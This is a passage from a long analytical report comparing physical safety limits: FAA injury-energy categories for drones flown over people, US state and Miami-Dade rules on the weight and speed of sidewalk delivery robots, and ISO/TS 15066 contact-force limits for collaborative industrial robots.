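The Category 1 rule is harder to justify for fast level flight than for a fall. The category has no speed limit of its own, so a drone that can reach Part 107's maximum of 100 miles per hour may fly that fast, with about 250 joules of kinetic energy. Even with the Phantom's favourable ratio, its impact would be equivalent to that of a rigid object carrying 21 joules, which is above the Category 2 limit.

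A commenter asked the FAA for a speed limit of 10 to 15 miles per hour in Category 1. Boeing wanted an injury limit of 10 foot-pounds (13.6 joules) in addition to the weight limit. The FAA refused both because it wanted pilots to be able to check whether a drone qualified by weighing it, and an energy limit would have required a test method. The exemption for light drones is therefore based on how easy weight is to check as well as on the physics of impact.

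Besides weighing the drone, the pilot has to decide whether its propellers would cut skin, and ASSURE found that all propellers can. The FAA tolerates an abrasion but not a laceration, which goes all the way through the skin. In Category 1 the pilot makes this judgement without submitting any evidence.

### The European limit of 80 joules

The EU's C1 class allows a drone to transfer up to 80 joules to the head, more than twice the Category 3 limit. EASA asked the FAA to bring the two limits closer together. According to the FAA's summary of its comments, EASA pointed out that both limits concern transferred energy and blunt injuries. It considered the missile-range data too conservative and had recalculated the energy values using the Gurdjian experiments, an older body of research on head impacts. It also argued that ASSURE's results supported 80 joules.

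The FAA cited the same experiments and ASSURE research for the opposite conclusion, that a higher limit would permit unacceptable injuries. It also noted that C1 drones must meet requirements for structure, navigation and radio links that Categories 2 and 3 lack. These requirements make a crash less likely but do not reduce the force of impact. The two regulators therefore disagreed partly about the evidence and partly about whether better reliability justifies a higher limit.

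The FAA does accept that trade in Category 4, which it added after critics complained that its 2019 proposal ignored reliability. A certified drone has no energy limit, but its owner has to maintain it according to approved instructions and usually keep maintenance records. The 2016 committee's own fourth category would have allowed Category 3 drones to fly over crowds under a written plan for managing the risk.

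For many European manufacturers, the 80-joule limit probably matters less than the alternative 900-gram limit, which requires no test. In the US, a 900-gram drone needs either an injury test or an airworthiness certificate to fly over people without a waiver.

### How a manufacturer shows compliance

Approval requires two documents. A "means of compliance" describes a method of testing, analysis or inspection. Anybody may write one, but the FAA has to accept it before manufacturers can rely on it. The manufacturer then tests its own model by that method and signs a "declaration of compliance" stating that the model passed. One commenter wanted the FAA to check the test data independently, but the agency chose instead to have the power to inspect factories and records, witness tests and withdraw its acceptance.

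The FAA supplied one simple method of its own. The manufacturer finds the drone's top speed in level flight and the speed at which it would hit the ground if it lost power at the greatest height it can reach. It combines these into the highest impact speed that a foreseeable failure could cause, and calculates:

E = 0.0155 × w × v²

Here w is the weight in pounds, v the speed in feet per second and E the energy in foot-pounds. A one-pound drone meets the Category 2 limit only if it never hits anyone at more than 26 feet per second, or 18 miles per hour. A three-pound drone has to stay below about 10 miles per hour.

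Hardly any useful drone could pass. Without air resistance, a falling drone's energy in foot-pounds is its weight in pounds times the distance it has fallen in feet. A three-pound drone reaches the Category 2 limit after falling 3 feet 8 inches and the Category 3 limit after 8 feet 4 inches. Even a 0.55-pound drone, which needs no test, would exceed the Category 2 limit after falling just over 20 feet.

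ASSURE told the FAA that no drone with a commercially viable payload could meet Category 2 using this method. The FAA acknowledged the method's limitations and said it expected industry to write better methods.

A more elaborate method can give a drone credit for flexible arms, padding or a protective cage. It can also count a flight mode that restricts height or speed, as long as the pilot cannot leave that mode by accident. The pilot can still leave it on purpose, so it is less secure than a limit built into the airframe. One commenter suggested that the Mavic Air, a small DJI drone, might qualify for Category 2 up to 50 feet and Category 3 up to 80 feet. Collision-avoidance sensors and warning sounds do not count in Categories 2 and 3, because they make an impact less likely without making it less severe.

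A method may also take account of a parachute. Two parachute companies, ParaZero and Indemnis, doubted that many drone models would meet the energy limits even with one. The head of the Memphis Fire Department's drone programme said his crews inspect their drones before every takeoff but would have no way to test a parachute. A parachute reduces injury only if it opens early enough, so the limit on severity comes to depend on the probability that the parachute works.

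### Accepted methods and qualifying drones

When it finished the rule, the FAA expected the first drones to qualify for Categories 2 and 3 within nine to twelve months of the rule taking effect. The rule took effect in April 2021, and the FAA was still accepting new methods of showing compliance years later. In *Accepted Means of Compliance for Small Unmanned Aircraft Category 3 Operations* (2024), it approved a method from Wingtra, a Swiss drone manufacturer. On the same day, it accepted version 2.1 of a method from Virginia Tech's drone test centre for both categories. The centre had earlier criticised the rigid-object limits as too conservative.

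The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance for Small Unmanned (sUA) Aircraft* (2025) added a method for both categories from AVSS, a Canadian company that makes drone parachutes. The notice gives no details of the test. The FAA must accept any revision of the method anew.

The FAA had expected standards bodies, which write common tests for a whole industry, to take the lead, but none of these three methods came from one. Even after the FAA accepts a method, each drone model still needs its own declaration and a label showing its category.

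Before the rule was final, the Commercial Drone Alliance, an industry group, predicted it would bring "no meaningful or scalable expansion" of commercial flights. The FAA thought many existing models could meet the limits, potentially with modifications. Judging by the calculation above, the alliance was probably right about manufacturers that have only the FAA's formula to work with. The FAA's prediction depends on manufacturers using better methods, which require testing that a small manufacturer may struggle to afford.

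### An accurate test or a crude weight limit

The 250-gram limit discourages protective equipment because it adds weight, but such equipment can help a drone qualify under an injury limit. Groups representing film studios and broadcasters told the FAA that cages, padding and parachutes are likely to reduce injuries.

Compliance can be expensive because some tests destroy several copies of a drone. A large manufacturer can afford this, but someone who has built a single drone at home cannot. The FAA lets home builders propose a method that does not wreck the aircraft, but they would have to supply supporting data and wait for the agency to accept the method. In effect, these requirements close Categories 2 and 3 to most home builders.

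Precise testing is also less useful when the limit itself is poorly justified. ASSURE's work with dummies and cadavers made it possible to compare the impact of a drone with that of a block of wood quite accurately, but the limits of 11 and 25 foot-pounds came from another field, without a stated probability of injury. A manufacturer may therefore spend a lot of money testing its drone against a rather arbitrary limit.

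Experience so far offers only weak evidence about whether the limits are too strict. The FAA issued 175 waivers for flights over people between 2016 and September 2020, and none of the holders reported an injury or property damage above $500. This record does not give an accident rate without the number of flight hours. The FAA had also reviewed each of those operations individually, which it does not do for flights under the categories.

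A weight limit seems better for very light drones, where a mistake in the calculation does little harm and a test might cost more than the aircraft. A test makes more sense for heavier models that sell in large numbers, because the manufacturer can spread the cost. The hardest cases are drones between 250 grams and about a kilogram. The EU's 900-gram option spares their manufacturers the cost of testing, but only a regulator that accepts something like 80 joules to the head could adopt it.

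### Larger drones flown beyond the pilot's sight

An injury limit of this kind would rule out most large drones, even with padding. A 55-pound drone at 25 miles per hour carries about 1,560 joules, which is 46 times the Category 3 figure and five times the energy a Phantom 3 could carry under the same limit.

As of early December 2026, US operators who want to fly drones beyond their line of sight still need individual approval, such as a waiver of Part 107's line-of-sight rule. The FAA expected applicants to support their requests with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, a method from an international group of aviation regulators. The applicant first assesses the inherent risk of the planned flight and then adds safeguards until the authority accepts the remaining risk, so approval does not depend on any single energy figure.

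The proposed Part 108 would replace much of this case-by-case work with general rules. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, argues that it could make such flights routine in emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics. Part 108 permits would restrict the drone's weight, the size of the fleet and the population density below, instead of setting an energy limit. In 2021 the FAA rejected density limits for flights over people as unnecessary because the four categories already reduced the risk sufficiently. A heavy delivery drone without an injury limit has no such protection, so the number of people underneath matters much more.

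The proposal also deals with midair collisions, which the injury limits do not cover. Crewed aircraft normally have priority over drones, but according to Ryan, Part 108 would require some of them to give way if they did not broadcast their position by radio. The exceptions would include aircraft using an airport or heliport, in the busier classes of controlled airspace, or over the most densely populated areas.

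This part of the proposal was so contentious that the FAA reopened public comments on it in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Where the exceptions apply, the drone would still have to give way, so near a heliport it would presumably need a way to detect a helicopter that isn't broadcasting a signal.

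## Weight and speed limits for sidewalk delivery robots

A sidewalk delivery robot stays on the ground, so its kinetic energy depends only on its weight and speed, and a legislature can cap that energy by limiting both. The energy of a falling drone depends on its height and drag as well as its weight. Roughly 2,000 delivery robots operate on US sidewalks and college campuses, according to Restaurant Business. They navigate with cameras and sensors, and many of them deliver restaurant meals.

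### How states define a delivery robot

Virginia passed the first state law for these robots in 2017. It defines an "electric personal delivery device" as an electrically powered machine for carrying goods that travels on sidewalks, shared-use paths and crosswalks, with or without a person in control (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2017). The definition covers only devices that weigh less than 50 pounds without cargo and have a maximum speed of 10 miles per hour. By the end of 2022, at least 23 states had some kind of law on delivery robots, according to the trade publication Supply Chain Dive.

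A robot that fits the legal definition of a personal delivery device is exempt from the rules for cars. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' *Automated Delivery Vehicles and Devices Whitepaper* treats these devices as outside the definition of a motor vehicle. The New Hampshire General Court's statutory definition, *Personal Delivery Device* (2022), states that a device operated in compliance with the law "is not a vehicle".

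The robot may also use the sidewalk, often with a pedestrian's rights. Virginia's operating rules, which FindLaw reproduces, give a robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk the same rights and responsibilities as a pedestrian. The New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* does the same but requires the robot to yield to pedestrians. Both states require brakes, an identifying number and at least $100,000 of liability insurance.

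Several states also limit how far local governments can restrict the robots. A New Hampshire town may not ban them, though it may "reasonably restrict" them after hearing from the people affected. *West Virginia Code §17C-24* bars local limits on the hours or zones of operation. Virginia's protection is narrower, since localities may regulate the robots but must let them use the edge of a slow road where there is no sidewalk.

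The speed limit in Virginia's 2017 law was a capacity limit, because the law's definition of a delivery robot excluded any that could go faster than 10 miles per hour. The state now has an operating rule instead, which forbids operators to exceed 10 miles per hour on sidewalks and crosswalks. New Hampshire made the same change between an earlier bill, posted by the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance, and the law it passed in 2022. The likely reason is that the later laws also allow robots on roads, where New Hampshire's limit is 20 miles per hour. A robot on a New Hampshire sidewalk may therefore be capable of twice the sidewalk limit, and pedestrians depend on its software or operator to keep it within that limit.

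### Who lobbied for which numbers

The weight limits seem to match the robots that companies wanted to use. Carl Hansen, who handles government relations for the robot company Coco, told Supply Chain Dive that a state's law often depends on which operator led the push for it. Starship Technologies, whose robot holds about 20 pounds of goods, worked on bills in 2017 and 2018 that suited its machine. Amazon and FedEx pushed for laws in 2019 and 2020 that suited theirs. FedEx's robot, Roxo, could carry 100 pounds.

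Hansen works for a competitor, but the dates fit his account. Virginia raised its limit from 50 pounds to 500 in 2020, according to VPAP's *Electric personal delivery devices; changes related to devices* (2020). Pennsylvania legalised robots of up to 550 pounds that year. Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians* reports that the bill passed mainly with Republican votes and became law without the governor's signature. Pedestrian groups, accessibility groups and unions such as the Teamsters have opposed such bills.

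Members of New Hampshire's House Transportation Committee watched a demonstration of FedEx's Roxo while considering a robot bill, according to Government Technology's *New Hampshire Lawmakers Consider Delivery Bot Legislation*. The earlier bill had set a weight limit of 80 pounds, which would probably have excluded Roxo, since it was built to carry 100 pounds. The 2022 law has no weight limit for delivery robots, and it is still in effect although FedEx has since cancelled Roxo.

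West Virginia appears to have copied New Hampshire's text. One of its provisions on hazardous materials still cites "RSA 259:40", a section of the New Hampshire statutes. West Virginia has no weight limit for delivery robots either.

The companies did not always get the laws they wanted. The governor of Kansas vetoed a robot bill in 2022 because it did not specify how much liability insurance operators would need or who would enforce the rules. Where bills did become law, nobody seems to have based the weight and speed limits on an injury threshold, although the FAA's advisers had tried to do this for drones.

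### Comparing the limits by kinetic energy

With weight w in pounds and speed v in miles per hour, the kinetic energy in joules is:

E = 0.0453 × w × v²

The table applies this to an empty robot at the highest weight and sidewalk speed that each law or bill allows.

| Law or bill | Weight limit | Sidewalk speed limit | Greatest energy when empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2017 | 50 lb | 10 mph | 227 J |
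| Virginia, since 2020 | 500 lb | 10 mph | 2,270 J |
| Georgia | 500 lb | 4 mph | 360 J |
| New Hampshire, earlier bill | 80 lb | 10 mph | 360 J |
| New Hampshire, 2022 law | none | 10 mph | no ceiling |
| Pennsylvania, 2020 | 550 lb | 12 mph | 3,590 J |
| West Virginia | none | 12 mph | no ceiling |
| Kentucky, 2026 bill | 500 lb | 10 mph | 2,270 J |

For comparison, a 75-kilogram (165-pound) adult jogging at 6 miles per hour has about 270 joules of kinetic energy. Virginia's original limits held a robot to slightly less than that, so it was reasonable to treat it much like a pedestrian. The 2020 law allowed ten times as much energy as the original limits, and the robots kept their pedestrian rights.

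Georgia allows sidewalk delivery robots to weigh 500 pounds and travel at 4 miles per hour, while New Hampshire supposedly allows 80 pounds at 10 miles per hour. A robot at either pair of limits has the same kinetic energy, though Supply Chain Dive used the two states to show how much states disagree. Georgia's robot is 6.25 times as heavy, but New Hampshire's is 2.5 times as fast, and kinetic energy increases with the square of speed, which makes up the 6.25-fold difference.

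New Hampshire's 80-pound limit applies to "mobile carriers", which transport their owner's belongings and stay within 25 feet of the owner, according to New Hampshire General Court's *Mobile Carrier* (2022). The state does not limit the weight of delivery robots that travel alone under remote supervision.

Equal energy would not make the Georgia robot and the 80-pound robot equally dangerous. Suppose a robot of mass M hits a standing person of mass m, and the two then move off together. The energy that goes into deforming the robot and the body is:

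E = ½ × (M × m ÷ (M + m)) × v²

For a 75-kilogram adult, this comes to about 90 joules with the Georgia robot and 245 with the lighter, faster one. Most of the heavy robot's energy stays in its own motion. But if the person is standing against a wall, nearly all of the 360 joules has to go into the robot or the person, with either robot.

Speed also affects how often robots hit people. If both robots brake at half the acceleration of gravity, the Georgia robot stops in 33 centimetres and the faster one needs 2 metres. Georgia's combination of weight and speed limits therefore looks safer for most encounters, although a 500-pound robot could injure someone by rolling over their foot.

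Pennsylvania sets high limits on both weight and speed, allowing a 550-pound robot to travel at 12 miles per hour on sidewalks. A robot at those limits has about ten times the maximum energy Georgia allows, and by the same reasoning a collision would leave a 75-kilogram adult moving at about 9 miles per hour. Eric Boerer of the advocacy group Bike Pittsburgh told the City Paper that 12 miles per hour is "extremely fast" for a sidewalk, where people walk at 3 or 4. On roads, Pennsylvania allows 25 miles per hour, which gives a robot of the same weight about 15,600 joules of kinetic energy.

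### Limits that leave out the cargo

The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to personal delivery devices* (2026), a bill from February, would limit a robot's weight to 500 pounds "excluding cargo", with no separate limit on the cargo. At 10 miles per hour, a 500-pound robot has 2,270 joules of kinetic energy when empty, 2,720 with 100 pounds of cargo and 4,530 with 500 pounds. The bill would also allow 20 miles per hour outside pedestrian areas, which quadruples each figure.

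The bill therefore limits the weight of the empty machine but not its energy in use. Virginia's 2017 law had the same gap, but it mattered less because the robots were small. If a 50-pound robot carried 20 pounds of goods, as Starship's could, its energy rose by 40%, to 317 joules. Pennsylvania's 550-pound limit also excludes cargo.

Excluding cargo makes compliance easier to check. A manufacturer can weigh one empty robot and know that every copy complies, whereas compliance with a limit on loaded weight would depend on what each restaurant or shop put inside. The US drone rules count everything on board, but a drone's pilot is usually present at takeoff and can check the weight, while a robot's operator may be in another city. Regulators could limit the loaded weight and require each robot to have a scale that prevents it from moving when overloaded. A simpler option would be to apply the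 limit to the empty weight plus the manufacturer's maximum load.

### Japan's limits on size and walking speed

An amendment to Japan's Road Traffic Act that came into force in April 2023 created a national category of small, remotely operated vehicles that may use sidewalks. They can be at most 120 centimetres long, 70 wide and 120 high, and they must be incapable of going faster than 6 kilometres per hour (3.7 miles per hour). Japan applies the same size and speed limits to powered wheelchairs. Operators must notify the local public safety commission in advance but do not need a permit.

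Japan's speed limit applies to how fast the robot is able to go, as the limit in Virginia's original law did. Japan sets no weight limit for these robots, but at the top speed allowed, even a 500-pound robot would have only about 315 joules of kinetic energy, less than Georgia allows.

The New Hampshire and West Virginia definitions have no equivalent limit on width. Two machines 70 centimetres wide can pass each other on a sidewalk 1.5 metres wide, so a wheelchair user has room to get past a robot that keeps to one side.

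### Collisions and injuries

The public record of injuries consists mostly of individual complaints. In July 2026, KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reported a Tempe woman's lawsuit against Starship. She alleges that one of its robots knocked her to the ground in the autumn of 2023, while she was working as a parking garage attendant at Arizona State University. The headline of *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) adds that the robot struck her repeatedly. The same article reports that a New Jersey man who says a robot hit him while he was cycling plans to sue Uber and a robot company.

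These two allegations, among some 2,000 robots, are weak evidence that serious injuries are uncommon, because many people who are hurt never sue and calculating an injury rate would require knowing how many miles the robots travel. The rules in Virginia, New Hampshire and West Virginia do not require operators to report collisions, so these states have no routine way to learn whether their limits work.

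The Arizona case, if the allegation is true, also illustrates amplification, in which a push releases more energy than it delivers. When a 75-kilogram adult falls over, their centre of mass drops by about 80 centimetres, releasing around 590 joules, more than twice the kinetic energy of a robot at Virginia's original limits. Lowering the robot's energy therefore helps only if it makes the push too weak to knock anyone over.

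### Blocked sidewalks

A stationary robot has no kinetic energy, but it can still keep a wheelchair user off the sidewalk. During a Starship trial at the University of Pittsburgh, a student who uses a wheelchair complained that a robot had trapped her in the street. It had stopped on the curb cut, the short ramp she needed to get back onto the sidewalk. The City Paper reports that Starship paused the trial and later resumed it.

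Delivery robots have caused obstructions in Miami. Miami New Times described one video of a robot in the way of an ambulance and another of a police officer trying to get around a robot. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes two robots that met outside a restaurant and blocked each other until one backed out. Poor sidewalks make such problems more likely. In a 2021 trial in Pittsburgh, Kiwibot's robots could not get past cracked paving and overgrown trees, and the company completed only four real deliveries.

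Rhonda Anderson, the vice mayor of Coral Gables, near Miami, has made the accessibility case most fully. In the Miami Herald's *Changes are coming for the food delivery robots in Coral Gables*, she says that the robots straddle the centre of the sidewalk and do not move aside for people with wheelchairs, walkers or strollers, which she considers a violation of the federal Americans with Disabilities Act. She also worries that a robot could knock over a child or force someone into traffic.

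Yariel Diaz, the director of accessibility at Serve Robotics, which operates the robots there, replied that the middle of the sidewalk is the safest place for them because it keeps them away from opening car doors and people who step in from the street. If a robot cannot get out of the way quickly, he said, it stops and a remote supervisor decides what to do. He added that robots wait through two or three light cycles at a crosswalk to let pedestrians go first. One of the city's commissioners said that robots had stopped to let him cross.

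Both accounts could be accurate, because stopping prevents a collision but obstructs the sidewalk. Someone on foot can step around a stopped robot, but Anderson pointed out that a wheelchair user may have to back up. A robot 70 centimetres wide in the middle of a 150-centimetre sidewalk leaves 40 centimetres on each side, which is too narrow for a wheelchair. Diaz explained why the robot travels in the middle, but that does not help someone who needs to get past. A lower speed limit could make the obstruction slightly worse, since a slower robot spends longer on the same stretch of sidewalk.

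Weight and speed limits also don't restrict what the robots' cameras record. Two proposed class actions in Illinois accuse Coco and Serve of scanning customers' faces and hands without consent (Oberoi, *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies*). Both companies deny it. Coco says it has not collected biometric data in Chicago, and Serve says its systems are not designed to identify individuals.

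### Local rules in South Florida

Florida gives robots a pedestrian's rights and duties on sidewalks and requires them to yield to people. Counties and cities may adopt rules for the robots' safe operation, but according to the Miami Herald, cities may not ban the robots or decide how many may operate.

Miami Beach was the first city in its county to regulate delivery robots. Miami Today's *Miami Beach puts delivery robots on shorter leash* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the city limited the robots to 8 miles per hour and required them to carry flags and lights and make a periodic sound. It also banned them from its beachfront and bayfront walks, from blocking ramps, and from standing idle on a sidewalk for more than 30 minutes. Operators need a permit for each robot, which costs $100 a year, and the city may impound robots that break the rules.

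Coral Gables followed with similar restrictions and a limit of 7 miles per hour. Like the state weight limits, this number came out of bargaining. Anderson had wanted 6, Serve preferred 8, and the commission settled on 7 at the mayor's suggestion. A robot has 23% less kinetic energy at 7 miles per hour than at 8, and 44% less at 6.

Miami-Dade County, which contains both cities, considered a much more detailed scheme. The July draft of its *Ordinance relating to the operation of personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2026) would have limited robots to 10 miles per hour on sidewalks, 6 in busy pedestrian areas and 5 in crosswalks. Every robot would have needed software that could automatically enforce these speeds and keep it out of forbidden areas. Because the speed limits varied by place, they would still have been operating rules, but the software would have made them hard limits.

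The draft contained no weight limit. Most of its other provisions were operating rules about obstruction. Robots could not block curb ramps, bus stops or fire hydrants, or stand idle on a sidewalk for more than 10 minutes outside a delivery. Operators would have had six hours to remove a broken robot after learning of it. Robots also had to stop automatically if they lost contact with the operator, but avoid stopping in a prohibited area at a prohibited time, so a robot that lost its signal there at such a time would have had to leave before stopping.

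The draft would also have let the county's transport department cap the number of robots under each permit and the number of permits in each zone. The cap on permits would have made it harder to evade the cap on robots by splitting a fleet among several companies. Limits on total numbers address obstruction better than limits on each robot, since ten light robots can block a sidewalk as well as ten heavy ones. But the draft said that fleet limits must not "effectively prohibit" robots in any zone, presumably to stay within state law. If the Herald is right about that law, even these weaker limits might not have survived a challenge.

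Some companies have held back voluntarily. Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, told Supply Chain Dive that the rapid spread of electric scooters had turned the public against them, and that robot companies did not want to repeat the mistake. Their restraint gives a city some protection while they need its goodwill, but it does not set a fixed limit.

The draft's insurance rule repeated the state minimum of $100,000 for the "combined operations" of all an operator's robots. Virginia, New Hampshire and West Virginia use the same formula. A company with 1,000 robots therefore needs no more coverage than a company with one, and a claim for a single broken hip could use up much of it. Miami Beach requires $100,000 per occurrence, so the full amount is available for each accident.

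The draft's reporting requirement was probably its most useful provision for judging the limits. Operators would have had to record every incident that caused injury or property damage and report it to the county within 24 hours. After a year or two, the county would have had the injury figures that the states lack.

The ordinance cleared the county's Transportation Committee in October, according to Miami Today's *Robot food cart rules require delivery slowdown* (2026). By mid-November, the sidewalk limit had fallen to 8 miles per hour, the crosswalk limit had doubled to 10 and the idling limit had tripled to 30 minutes, according to Hits 97.3's *Miami-Dade Delivery Robots Could Soon Face New Speed Limits and Fines!* (2026). The higher crosswalk limit may have been meant to get robots out of the way of cars, since a robot traveling at the earlier limit of 5 miles per hour takes about eight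 seconds to cross a 60-foot road.

Commissioners were due to take a final vote on 17 November, but the plan failed because of its cost. Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026) reported on 2 December that the plan would have cost more to run than its fees would bring in, which the county code does not allow.

Permits, zones and incident reports take far more staff time than weighing a robot. Miami Beach charges $100 per robot, so a fleet of 100 would bring in $10,000 a year, which would not pay for one inspector.

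## Force limits for robots that touch people

Factories usually keep industrial robots behind fences because a large arm can kill someone who steps into its path. Power and force limiting lets a robot work without a fence and bump into people, as long as no contact exceeds the force and pressure limits for the body part it hits. Manufacturers sell arms designed for this, called collaborative robots or cobots, which have light parts, rounded edges and sensors that detect contact. The limits are meant to prevent pain, so they are much stricter than the FAA's limits for drones, which are meant to prevent serious injury or death.

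### The standards and their legal force

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its first part is for robot manufacturers and its second is for integrators, the firms that install robots in workplaces. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2011 edition did not cover cobots. To address this, ISO published a technical specification in 2016, ISO/TS 15066, which describes four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. Only one of them, power and force limiting, allows for physical contact between a person and a moving robot.

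In 2025 ISO merged the specification into a new edition of ISO 10218. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the contact limits moved unchanged into Annex M of the second part. Hartmann and colleagues class that annex as informative, which means it offers guidance rather than requirements.

ISO is a private body, so its standards bind a company only if a law, regulator or contract requires them. EU machinery law sets general safety requirements and presumes that a manufacturer meets them if it follows a "harmonised" standard, one the European Commission has listed for this purpose. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 had this status. Hartmann and colleagues describe the new edition as a global document without mandatory regional endorsement.

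The United States and Canada adopted the earlier version of ISO 10218 as national standards, and RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reported that both planned to adopt the new version. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, has no rule specific to robots, but it can penalise an employer who ignores a recognised hazard, and a national standard is good evidence that the industry recognised the hazard. So the limits probably matter most after an accident, when an employer who exceeded them has to explain why.

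### The pain study

A research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers drew up the first limits, which later went into ISO/TS 15066, according to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from the insurers' umbrella organisation, DGUV. Researchers at the University of Mainz then measured when pressure begins to hurt. They tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body with an algometer, which presses a probe against the skin with increasing force until the person reports pain.

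ISO/TS 15066 sets its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the Mainz results, which means that three-quarters of the subjects reported pain at or below that pressure. Pain usually begins well before injury, however, so a worker who feels a contact at the limit should not be injured. The study included no children, an omission that matters much more for robots in homes than for those in factories.

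The Mainz researchers pressed slowly, as a robot does when it traps someone's hand against a table. ISO/TS 15066 calls this quasi-static contact. A bump, which it calls transient contact, lasts less than half a second and leaves the body part free to recoil. The specification allows twice as much force and pressure in a bump as in quasi-static contact, except on the skull, forehead and face, where the limits are the same for both.

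The evidence for this doubling is thin. The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2019) searched the literature for studies in which volunteers had suffered at most a bruise. It found only a few on impacts and concluded that the existing data were not enough to set the limits. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues) describes most of the specification's limits as preliminary, and the specification states that new research may change them.

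### Turning a force into a speed

A robot's controller cannot measure the force of an impact before it happens, so engineers convert the permitted force into a permitted speed. To derive the conversion, Zanella and colleagues treat the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k.

On contact the spring compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. By then it has absorbed this much energy:

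E = ½ × μ × v², where μ = (m_R × m_H) ÷ (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is the reduced mass, and the formula is the one that gave the energy of a sidewalk robot's collision with a pedestrian. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F² ÷ 2k. Setting the two energies equal, with F as the greatest permitted force, gives the greatest permitted speed:

v = F ÷ √(k × μ)

ISO/TS 15066 permits a force of 140 newtons on the chest in clamping and twice that, 280 newtons, in a brief contact. It gives the chest an effective stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. It estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load.

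Suppose an arm has 20 kilograms of moving parts and holds a 2-kilogram object. Its effective mass is 20 ÷ 2 + 2 = 12 kilograms, and the reduced mass is 12 × 40 ÷ 52 = 9.2 kilograms. The permitted speed is then 280 ÷ √(25,000 × 9.2) = 0.58 metres per second, less than half of walking pace. A heavier load lowers it:

| Load | Robot's effective mass | Reduced mass | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
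| none | 10 kg | 8.0 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| 2 kg | 12 kg | 9.2 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| 10 kg | 20 kg | 13.3 kg | 0.48 m/s |
| 30 kg | 40 kg | 20.0 kg | 0.40 m/s |

The speed falls slowly because the reduced mass can never exceed the mass of the body part. Even a very heavy robot could touch a free chest at 0.28 metres per second without exceeding 280 newtons. But such a robot would hardly slow down on contact. Zanella and colleagues warn that its remaining energy can set the person moving, and a fall may do more harm than the contact itself.

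At the limit, the chest absorbs 280² ÷ (2 × 25,000) = 1.6 joules. The stricter of the FAA's two limits for drones over people is 14.9 joules, more than nine times as much. The limits differ because they have different aims, and presumably also because a cobot may bump the same worker many times in a week, while few people will ever be hit by a drone.

A draft ISO standard on contact with machinery in general limits energy as well as force and pressure. It allows 0.18 joules per square centimetre for the mildest of its five groups of contacts. The FAA's advisory committee had suggested 12 joules per square centimetre for drones, about 67 times as much. The draft covers the body only up to the shoulders, so it gives no limit for the head.

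### Trapped hands and sharp tools

If the worker in the example has their back to a wall, their chest cannot recoil. The force limit drops to 140 newtons, and the calculation uses the robot's whole effective mass of 12 kilograms instead of the reduced mass. The permitted speed becomes 140 ÷ √(25,000 × 12) = 0.26 metres per second, less than half the earlier figure.

ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force when a body part is clamped but still treats that part as free to move, which Zanella and colleagues criticise. The error is small for the chest, which is heavy, but larger for a hand, which has an effective mass of only 0.6 kilograms in the specification. For a 12-kilogram robot, the specification's formula permits about 4.6 times the speed that would keep a trapped hand within its force limit.

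The estimate of the robot's mass is also crude. How heavy an arm feels in a collision depends on its posture and direction of motion. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the specification's rule often overestimated this mass, making the robot needlessly slow. In some postures the rule underestimates it, and the robot may then move too fast.

Both problems concern the arm, but the tool it carries can matter more. Roberta Nelson Shea, who oversees technical compliance at the cobot manufacturer Universal Robots, asked whether a "wimpy" robot that handles a knife would be acceptable, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. The pressure limit suggests it would not. ISO/TS 15066 permits 120 newtons per square centimetre when a robot clamps the breastbone, so an edge touching 5 square millimetres of skin may press with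 only 6 newtons, about the weight of 600 grams, and a blade could probably cut with less.

For this reason an integrator has to assess the entire application. Sirris, a Belgian research centre for industry, lists the tool, the workpiece and the process among the factors to consider, and recommends testing every robot cell. RIA (2018), the US robotics trade association, published methods for measuring forces and pressures and warned that a force-limited robot is not safe "out of the box". The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 no longer classes robots themselves as collaborative, only applications. A factory that gives its cobot a new gripper or a heavier part therefore has to assess the contacts again.

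### The cost of protecting the head

ISO/TS 15066 tells designers to prevent contact with the head wherever reasonably practicable, for instance by keeping the arm's path low. Where they cannot, the robot has to move very slowly. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a light arm popular in research, with no tool or load attached. On average, it could safely touch a chest that was free to move at 1.55 metres per second, but a face at only 0.22 metres per second.

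These averages apply only when the controller can determine the arm's exact effective mass and which part of the body the arm might hit, and when nothing can trap the person. Without this information, the controller has to use worst-case values. With the specification's estimate of the robot's mass and a face that might be trapped, the limit falls to 0.10 metres per second. At that speed, the arm needs ten seconds to move one metre, compared with less than one second at the chest limit.

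A factory could recover much of the lost speed with cameras that track the worker. Zanella and colleagues favour this, though they accept that the technology is immature and that many smaller firms prefer a simple system. It also makes safety depend on the cameras. If they miss a worker, the robot may speed up with someone in its path, whereas a robot that always moves slowly would still protect that worker.

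Both speeds concern a single collision. Somebody who guides a robot by hand all day, or carries one end of a panel while the robot carries the other, may strain a joint without feeling a force above the limit. Zanella and colleagues note that existing standards do not address such injuries. In the terms used for drones and trading, the force limit is a per-unit limit, and there is no aggregate limit.

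### Weak motors and software limits

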